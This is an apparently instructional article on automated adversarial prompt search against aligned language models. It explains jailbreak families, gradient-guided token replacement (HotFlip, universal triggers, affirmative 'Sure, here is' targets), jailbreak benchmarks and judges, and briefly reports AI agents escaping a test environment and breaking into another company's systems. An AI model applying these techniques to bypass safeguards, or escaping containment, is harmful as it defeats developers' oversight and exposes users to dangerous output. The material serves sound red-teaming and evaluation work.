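# Finding prompts that recover unlearned behaviour and personal information from aligned language models

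## Aligned models, unlearned behaviour and adversarial prompts

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it further to make a chat assistant, and part of that training aims to stop certain outputs, such as help with dangerous requests or long passages copied from the training text. This mostly works on ordinary inputs, but unusual ones can bring the unwanted outputs back. Researchers have written programs that search for such inputs, and developers and outside testers use them to learn how much of the old behaviour remains.

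### How developers make a chat model

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. A sampling program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write as

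$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the input and $H$ is the number of tokens in the reply. If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given everything before it, the reply has probability 0.36. A model that gives the opening word of an answer one chance in a thousand gives every answer beginning with that word at most one chance in a thousand, however natural the rest would be. The figure never reaches zero, though, because the function that computes it (the softmax) assigns every token a positive value.

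In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, so that it gives higher probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model already has most of its general abilities but does not yet tend to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name, then continues with text about governors and executive orders and with fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had assistant training, names the president, adds the dates in office and stops.

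Instruction tuning produces much of that change. Developers continue training the model to predict the next token, now on example requests paired with good responses. They usually score its predictions only on the response, so that it learns to write responses and not users' questions. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after only a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

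Training on human preferences comes next. People compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which assigns each response a score $r$. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

so a lead of two points corresponds to a preference of about 88%. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Instruction tuning only shows the model what to write, whereas preference training also marks whole responses as bad, and this makes it a natural place to teach refusal: if the guidelines favour declining a certain kind of request, a polite refusal outscores a helpful answer. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as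 mathematics problems. A model that has gone through such training, and now follows instructions, behaves as an assistant and refuses certain requests, is an aligned model.

Before a user's message reaches an aligned model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that separates the developer's instructions (the system message), the user's words and the assistant's replies. In Lambert's example, the developer uses the system message to ask for answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software joins the two messages into a single sequence, with markers around each, and ends it with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes its reply by continuing the sequence.

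The chat template limits what an attacker can do. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that chat users can write anything in their message but cannot alter the template's markers, and that the last tokens before the reply always belong to the template. Some earlier attack methods assumed control of the text directly before the output, which makes an attack much easier. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can drop the template, but a test without it does not measure what an ordinary chat user could achieve.

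### Three kinds of unlearned behaviour

Unlearned behaviour is behaviour that developers tried to remove through later training. The term covers three situations, which differ in what the developers wanted to change.

In the most familiar case, alignment training discourages a response. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to decline all requests for insults, and a user asks for a rude limerick about a teapot. The base model's training data included many limericks and insults, but the aligned model apologises and offers a kind limerick instead. The developer has set a policy about what to answer and has not tried to delete what the model learned about rhyme or rudeness. Refusals of dangerous requests work the same way, though the potential harm is greater.

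In machine unlearning, developers train or edit a finished model to remove specific knowledge. To create a harmless test case, Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, invented 156 people and assigned each a birthplace from a list of twelve cities. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of 108 of them, then tried to make the models forget 48 of those people's birthplaces while retaining the other 60.

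Researchers disagree about what counts as "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for a strict standard. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ the part to forget, the unlearned model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. They object that much of the published work on unlearning only suppresses particular outputs, scrambles internal signals, overwrites facts or makes the model refuse. Common usage remains wider than their definition, so a claim of successful unlearning means little unless readers know what the unlearned model was compared with.

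The remaining case is memorised text. A base model trained on thousands of web pages containing a popular software licence may recite the whole licence when given its first line. An assistant given the same line will more likely explain what the licence permits. Pretraining directly rewards recitation because the model is trained to predict the true next token. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* that alignment training no longer does so. Recitation can therefore fade even if no developer targeted that particular text, because the model has learned to respond differently.

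The categories overlap. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) consider someone who asks a developer to make a model stop reproducing a song or a book. The text is memorised, and the proposed remedy is machine unlearning. A corpus of trillions of tokens holds many copies, quotations and near-duplicates of the text, and the person usually cannot say which of them the model draws on. Even the set $F$ in the strict definition is therefore hard to write down.

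### Removed, or only improbable?

In the limerick, birthplace and licence examples, training may have removed the model's ability to produce the output, or it may only have made the output unlikely on ordinary inputs.

Asking a model ordinary questions will not settle whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. In Kaleem's experiment, one set of models learned the invented birthplaces and then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so the facts were still encoded in those layers. A comparison model had never seen the 48 people. Kaleem asked both kinds of model about the birthplaces, in the training wording and in paraphrase, and measured how well the answers distinguished the two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were between 0.51 and 0.58. The experiment shows that a model can stop giving facts in its answers while still encoding them,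 but it used small models and one-token answers, and it cannot show how often real unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it.

Nasr and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when an aligned model appeared to recite almost nothing. Either the model had memorised little, or alignment stopped it from outputting what it had memorised.

There is some reason to expect that models often keep the capacity for behaviour they were trained to unlearn. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes instruction tuning as drawing out and formatting abilities from pretraining more than teaching new ones. Lambert calls a broader version of this idea the elicitation theory, and expects it to hold mainly for light training, since developers of frontier models now spend far more computation on reinforcement learning than they used to. The theory only covers what later training adds, so what such training can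 erase has to be tested model by model.

A test also needs a standard for what counts as recovery. No output has a probability of exactly zero, so a model's ability to produce a string doesn't show that the knowledge survived. Someone guessing among Kaleem's twelve cities would be right about one time in twelve, so a prompt that yields one correct birthplace is no evidence of surviving knowledge. An output is evidence if the prompt makes it likely and a model without the knowledge would not have produced it.

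### Adversarial prompts, by hand and by search

An adversarial prompt is an input chosen by a person or an algorithm to make a model produce output it was trained to avoid. Many adversarial prompts make no sense to a human reader. They can also be written without malicious intent. Carlini and colleagues used them mainly to measure how a model behaves in the worst case, with no particular attacker in mind.

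People wrote the early adversarial prompts by hand. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the word "jailbreak" for a prompt intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. They sort hand-written jailbreaks into two families. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by assigning it a role in which refusal would be out of character. Others put the request in a form the model can understand but its safety training hardly covered, such as a less common language. Writing these prompts takes ingenuity, and they are a weak measuring tool because the result depends on who wrote them and how long that person kept trying.

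Automatic search uses a program instead of a person to write prompts. The tester chooses a target output and a loss, a number that falls as that output becomes more probable. The program then proposes changes to the prompt, keeps those that lower the loss, and repeats. It often makes these changes in a trigger, a short sequence of tokens added to the request, which is called a suffix if it comes at the end. A line of work from the triggers of Wallace and colleagues in 2019 to the suffixes of Zou and colleagues in 2023 uses the gradient to help choose the changes. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change under a small change to the input. Other methods use a second language model to write candidate prompts and a third to judge the replies. With any of these methods, another tester can rerun the search with the same budget, which makes the results easier to compare.

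Gradient search came from research on images, where it works very well, but the methods do not carry over directly to text. A pixel's brightness varies almost continuously, so a program can follow the gradient, alter every pixel a little at once, and still have a valid image with a lower loss. Tokens are discrete. A small step from the internal representation of "teapot" generally lands on a point that corresponds to no token, and rounding to the nearest real one can undo the gain. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a suffix of 20 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible values. Carlini and colleagues measured the difference between image and text attacks in 2023. Against Vicuna, an aligned open-weight model of the time, the better of two text attacks made the model emit a chosen toxic string in only 8% of cases, even with the adversarial tokens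 placed after the question. Attacks through images succeeded easily on models that accept both images and text. The text attacks also failed when the researchers built cases in which a working text prompt certainly existed, so their low success rate against Vicuna may reflect weak search rather than a robust model.

### Who has access to what

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so the choice of method depends on the tester's access. A tester with white-box access has the weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate grey-box level, where the tester sees some internal quantities, such as the log-probabilities of output tokens.

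Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes the training data, which matters for memorised text. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it, as do Vassilev and colleagues. In practice, people often have access to a model without access to its training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can compute any gradient but may be unable to check whether a suspicious passage was in the training set.

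Developers have the model's weights, gradients and data. Users of open-weight models have the weights and can run the same gradient searches as the developer if they have the hardware. Customers of a paid interface have black-box access, sometimes with log-probabilities.

Outside auditors mostly have the kind of access that customers have, not the kind developers have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. Time is also short. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have legitimate reasons for limiting access, since deeper access can expose trade secrets and private information.

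External investigators' access can be severely limited even after a serious incident. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and lacked even black-box access to the main model involved, meaning they could not query it.

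Black-box testers cannot compute a closed model's gradients, but they can run a gradient-based search on an open-weight model and try the resulting prompt on the closed one. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that such prompts sometimes transfer.

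## Setting the target, the access and the score

Before starting a search, a tester decides which output to look for, what access the search program will have to the model, which part of the input it may change, how much computation it may use and how to score the replies. Two teams can use the same search method on the same model and publish very different success rates because they made these choices differently.

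Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, fit more than forty search recipes into a single statement of the problem:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of triggers the tester allows, and $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the fixed text before and after the trigger in the $i$-th input. The symbol $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $y_i$ is the target for that input and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The program searches for a trigger that works on a single request if there is one input, or a universal trigger if there are many. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's demonstration, the request is for instructions on picking a lock, the trigger follows it as a suffix, and the target is a reply that begins by agreeing to help.

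### The output sought

An exact string is the strictest target and the easiest to score, since a program only has to compare two pieces of text. Half of AdvBench, a 2023 test set by Zou and colleagues, consists of 500 harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens. The other half consists of 500 instructions, for which any reply that makes a reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success.

The choice of target can change how methods compare. On Vicuna-7B, an older search called AutoPrompt produced the exact string in 25% of cases, against 88% for Zou and colleagues' search. When any compliant answer counted, the figures were 95% and 99%, so a tester who measured only compliance would have thought the two methods about equally strong.

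Memorised training text is a harder case because the tester usually doesn't know what the model memorised and so has no target string. The tester instead looks for prompts that make the model emit a lot of unusual text, then checks whether any of it matches known documents. In tests of machine unlearning, the tester knows which answer to look for, as with Kaleem's invented birthplaces.

### Access, editable text and budget

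An attacker who has a model's weights may not need an adversarial prompt, because further training could remove the alignment. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, and therefore recommend judging defences mainly against attackers who cannot see the weights or the main parts of the defence. White-box tests are still useful for finding out how badly a model can behave. When a tester searches for a prompt on one model and tries it on another, the results should state what access the tester had to each.

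The editable part of the input is usually a short suffix. Zou and colleagues let the program change only 20 tokens after the request, so the model still received the original question. When the target was an exact string, they used the trigger as the whole user message.

In research on images, testers limit how much each pixel may change, so that people don't notice the difference. Jain and colleagues see little point in a similar limit for language models, because nobody inspects the inputs and models accept very long ones. They propose limiting computation instead, and give Zou and colleagues' budget as 513,000 model evaluations. This covers 500 steps on two models, with 512 trial replacements and one gradient computation per model at each step.

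The number of queries used varies enormously between methods. In April 2024, the public leaderboard described in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) listed attacks on one defended Llama 2 model with average query counts from 25 to 12.8 million. The attack with 25 queries started from suffixes its developers had already found, so its count may leave out much of the work.

### The loss, and why searches aim at "Sure"

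When the target is a known string, the standard loss is its negative log probability. For a target $x^\star$ of $H$ tokens following an input $x_{1:n}$,

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token adds its own penalty. A loss of zero would mean the model writes the target with probability 1.

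Suppose the tester wants the assistant that declines to write a rude limerick about a teapot to start its reply with three tokens: "Sure", a comma and "here". Without a suffix, the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. The penalties, using natural logarithms, are 3.91, 0.69 and 0.11, for a loss of 4.71. The search finds a suffix that raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. The loss falls to 0.79, and the probability of the whole opening rises from 0.9% to 45.6%. Most of the improvement comes from the first token, because the model had been more likely to start with an apology. Some programs divide the loss by the number of tokens, which would give 1.57 and 0.26 here, so losses from different programs may not be comparable.

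Searches aim for an affirmative opening rather than a specific full response. If the request is for a rude limerick, a search for one particular limerick would ignore all the other acceptable ones, including some that the model is more likely to write. That limerick would also be useless as a target for any other request, whereas an affirmative opening can be adapted to each one. The method relies on the model continuing as it began, since the most likely text after a sentence that agrees to help is usually the help itself.

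The target opening should mention the request. Zou and colleagues warn that if the target is only the word "Sure", the search may find a suffix instructing the model to ignore the question and do something harmless. They therefore used openings that restate the task. In this example, the opening would be "Sure, here is a rude limerick about a teapot".

Even with this precaution, a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because the loss covers only the opening. The model may go on to write a harmless limerick, refuse in the second sentence or produce nonsense. If the software always picks the most probable token, the probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 produce the opening every time, but if it samples tokens according to their probabilities, the opening appears in fewer than half the replies. Other losses and targets can work better than this one, but the tester still has to read or score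 the complete reply.

### Judging the replies

The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the prompt produced the output sought, as judged by a stated scoring rule. The simplest rule for compliance is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count a success if none appears. This rule misses some successes. If the prompt asks for an insult about a teapot and the model replies "I'm sorry, but your teapot is an insult to tea", the rule counts a refusal although the model has complied. It can also count false successes, such as a reply that merely repeats the request.

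*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. The researchers tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and the replies back into English. Phrase matching gave it the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, but a language model scoring the usefulness of the answers ranked it last, at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

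Researchers usually check automatic rules against human labels. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, and the experts agreed about 95% of the time. Chao's team also added 100 harmless examples, then compared six automatic judges with the majority label. Five of the results are below.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
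| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

False positives do most damage when real successes are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

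$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\,\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose an attack really works 5% of the time. With the error rates in the table, phrase matching would report about 66%, and even Llama 3 70B would report about 16%. Error rates also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on two equally vulnerable systems and still reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

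A yes-or-no label also treats a vague answer and a detailed one alike. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a graded score to correct this. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

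A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.5. A refusal scores zero, as does a willing but empty reply. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated the human score by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. Phrase matching also tended to rank the better jailbreaks lower. Its ranking of methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, compared with 0.846 for StrongREJECT.

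StrongREJECT still does well against newer judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September 2026) found that StrongREJECT and JADES, which splits a request into smaller criteria, agreed best with people. The paper also found that every judge had more trouble once the obvious refusals were gone and only ambiguous answers remained. Souly and colleagues validated the StrongREJECT rubric with particular judge models, so anyone who substitutes another model should repeat the check against human labels.

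### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are shared test sets with fixed scoring procedures. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. It counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the code is faulty or the instructions are wrong, to measure the safeguards separately from the model's skill. StrongREJECT measures something different, so the two can score the same reply differently without either being wrong. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, HarmBench counts a reply as a success only if the actual text appears.

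Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing only the length of the reply could change the success rate, as measured by phrase matching, by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and reserved 410 behaviours for final testing. Developers may not use these behaviours to tune attacks or defences.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmless ones show whether a defence works by refusing too much. Chao and colleagues also store the adversarial prompts and the replies so others can rescore them.

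Researchers were still using HarmBench in November 2026. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a 75% success rate against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on all 400 text behaviours, so the set still exposes weaknesses in recent models. Success rates depend heavily on the attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, lists one attack that succeeded on 96% and 91% of HarmBench requests against two older models but on none against o1-mini and Claude 3.7. Another attack succeeded on 82% and 85% against the older models and still on 68.5% and 79.5% against the newer ones. Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded against o1-mini 16.5% of the time on HarmBench and 36% on a newer set.

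Public benchmarks quickly become less useful because developers can tune their models to them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites an assessment that most of them have almost no useful lifetime. It also notes that benchmarks divide harms into different categories, so a result for one category on JailbreakBench doesn't carry over to another benchmark.

Some test sets contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. AdvBench is also repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. A suffix that works on one of these will probably work on many of the others.

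### The jailbreak tax

An attack can get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer. Judging the quality of dangerous instructions takes expertise, and a tester rarely has an unrestricted version of the same model to compare with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by training or instructing models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define the tax as

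$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer.

On Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that normally gets 93.9% of these mathematics problems right, PAIR had a jailbreak tax of about 91%, which would leave roughly 8% of the model's answers correct. Adding an instruction that cancelled the refusal rule did not reduce accuracy, so the model had kept its ability and PAIR was interfering with it. The researchers found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax.

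They also tested a refusal that the model's developer had trained into it. They reworded mathematics problems to be about dangerous objects, which Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused to count, and wrote a control version about unicorns and other odd but harmless things. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with the control.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement from the small to the large Llama 3.1 models. The attacks may explain part of the difference, since 19 of the 28 used ciphers, which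 a weaker model may fail to decode. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Accuracy fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions of recall. Developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a strong model's answers useless, and testers should measure the quality of answers separately from compliance.

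### One attempt or five hundred

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 63.4% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. The model is the same in each case, so the increase comes only from making more attempts.

The success rate over many attempts depends on how $p$ varies across requests as well as on its average. If every request in a test has a 1% chance of success per attempt, nearly all will have succeeded at least once after 500 attempts each. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half have none, the average is the same, but the final rate is only about 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they sampled replies from Llama 2 models under many settings. More random sampling hardly changed the average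 success of a single attempt, except at the highest settings, but it moved more requests away from a near-zero chance, so success over 49 attempts rose.

They found the same problem in a published comparison of two attacks with rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers had generated 392 replies to each request for the first attack and picked the most promising, but had generated only one for the second, a gradient search. The two percentages therefore measure different things and don't show which attack is better.

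Repeating an unmodified request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with very random sampling, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study succeeded on 88% of the same requests, with a slightly different judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unmodified AdvBench requests 100 times at an ordinary sampling setting. They measured success on all 50 with phrase matching and on half with a StrongREJECT-style judge, while their own informal reading suggested about 42%.

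Combining several prompts raises the figure in the same way. When Zou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests, but at least one of several suffixes succeeded on 86.6%. For PaLM 2, they also allowed eight replies per prompt. Counting any success estimates what a persistent attacker could get, whereas an average over prompts estimates how well a typical prompt works.

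### What to disclose

For a success rate to be comparable with another, a report must state:

- the requests, how the testers chose them, and whether the rate counts individual replies or requests with at least one success;
- the definition of success, the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and its error rates against human labels for each model and attack;
- the model version, system message, sampling settings and maximum reply length;
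- the access used in the search and in the final test, the part of the input the program could change, and the rule for stopping;
- the number of search steps, prompts and replies per request, with any calls to helper models;
- the result for unmodified requests with the same number of replies.

The judge that guides a search should not also provide the final score, since the search may have found prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Small test sets also make the score less certain. With 50 requests, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points at 90% confidence.

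A usable result for the teapot assistant might read like this, with invented numbers. The testers took 100 requests for insults that the model normally refuses and sampled 20 replies to each, both with and without one 20-token suffix. At least one reply scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT for 37 requests with the suffix and 9 without it. The testers found the suffix in 500 steps with white-box access to the same model, using ten other requests. A reader can see that the suffix added 28 successes and that a user without one could still get an insult by asking often enough.

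## Gradient-guided token replacement and universal triggers

A tester with white-box access can compute the loss for any trigger but has to choose which triggers to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token of a 20-token suffix, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. A method from 2017 estimates the effect of every such change from one gradient computation, and later gradient searches on text build on it.

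### Estimating the effect of a replacement

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. Only certain embeddings correspond to real tokens, but the loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding all the same. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token, $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $e$. The first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight-line function around $e$, gives

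$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)^\top g$$

The estimated change in the loss is therefore $(e' - e)^\top g$, which multiplies each coordinate of the difference between the two embeddings by the matching coordinate of the gradient and adds the results. The most promising replacement has the most negative estimate.

This example uses two coordinates, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. Suppose the current token's embedding is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, so the loss rises as the first coordinate increases and falls as the second increases.

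| Candidate | Difference from current token | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $0 - 1 = -1$ |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $(-2, 0)$ | $-1 + 0 = -1$ |

The program ranks $(0, 1)$ first. The ranking doesn't need the subtraction, because $e^\top g$ is 0.5 for every candidate. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses the same estimate to craft documents that mislead a language model when it retrieves them, and drops the constant for this reason. Multiplying the embedding table by the gradient once then ranks the entire vocabulary.

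Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the estimate to attack a news classifier that read text one character at a time. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ subtracts 1 in one position and adds 1 in another, so the estimated change in the loss $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

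This is the same quantity as before, because a token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted the classifier to make mistakes, so they looked for the largest increase in the loss on the correct label instead of the largest decrease in the loss on a target.

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for every possible swap. Testing each swap directly would take 13,800 forward passes for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70. To combine several swaps, the program uses beam search. It keeps a small number of the best partly altered texts, computes a new gradient for each and adds one more swap.

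Using a beam of ten texts and changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of articles. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" made the classifier label a world news story as science and technology. Such changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy at sorting the articles fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

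Swapping whole words was much harder, since replacing "good" with "bad" changes the meaning of a review. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to keep roughly the same meaning, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### Errors over large jumps

The straight-line approximation is reliable only close to the current token, and the replacement may be far away. In the example above, suppose the loss curves upwards, so the true change is the estimate plus 0.75 times the squared distance. The squared distances are 2, 1 and 4, so the true changes are 0, −0.25 and +2. The top-ranked candidate leaves the loss unchanged, and of the two that tied for second place, one lowers the loss and the other raises it considerably.

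Errors of this kind are common in real models. For tokens shortlisted by a gradient search, *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the predicted ranking with the true changes in loss. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect. Penalising distant tokens raised it to 0.285.

That test covered only tokens that the gradient ranked near the top. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) also sampled from the rest of the vocabulary while searching for text that strongly activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. Among the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, a high rank hardly made an improvement more likely, although the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the large gains. Across the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among better-ranked tokens. The gradient estimate is therefore useful for making a shortlist but doesn't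 reliably identify the best token on it, so a search should run the model on the shortlisted tokens before accepting one. Plain HotFlip, which relies most directly on the estimate, performed much worse than the 13 other methods in a 2026 comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif.

### The search for a universal trigger

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the estimate to look for one trigger that would work on every input. Their objective, in the notation used earlier, is

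$$t^* = \arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t \oplus x)) \big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\tilde{y}$ is the output the attacker wants. The expectation is an average over inputs, so a trigger scores well only if it works on many of them. Anyone can then reuse it on new text without access to the model's weights.

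The search runs as follows:

1. The tester chooses the trigger's length and fills it with a neutral token, for example "the the the".
2. The program joins the trigger to every input in a batch and computes the loss for the target output.
3. For each position in the trigger, it averages the gradient over the batch, ranks the vocabulary with the first-order estimate and keeps the top $k$ candidates.
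4. Working from left to right, it tries those candidates at each position, measures the actual loss on the batch and keeps the best $b$ versions of the trigger.
5. It repeats the process on further batches until the trigger settles.

For sentiment classification, Wallace and colleagues used $k = 20$ and $b = 1$, so one pass over a three-word trigger tested 60 versions. They used 40 candidates for sentence-pair classification and 100 for text generation, again with $b = 1$. For reading comprehension they used 20 candidates and $b = 5$, because keeping several versions helped a great deal there but hardly at all in classification. Testing several candidates instead of using only the top-ranked one greatly improved the results. Random restarts ended with similar losses, which suggests that many different triggers work.

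Another method, moving a small step along the gradient and rounding to the nearest real token, converged more slowly. For models that split words into pieces, the program also has to turn the trigger back into text and tokenise it again after a replacement, because the same text may split into different tokens.

Only the loss changes from task to task. For classification, it is the negative log probability of the target label. A reading comprehension model answers a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a paragraph. For these models, the attacker puts a chosen false answer inside the trigger, keeps it fixed and optimises the words around it. The loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the false answer's start and end positions.

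Text generation needs a looser target, because a good language model continues whatever the user wrote and no single sentence fits every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed at a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of texts with similar content and minimised

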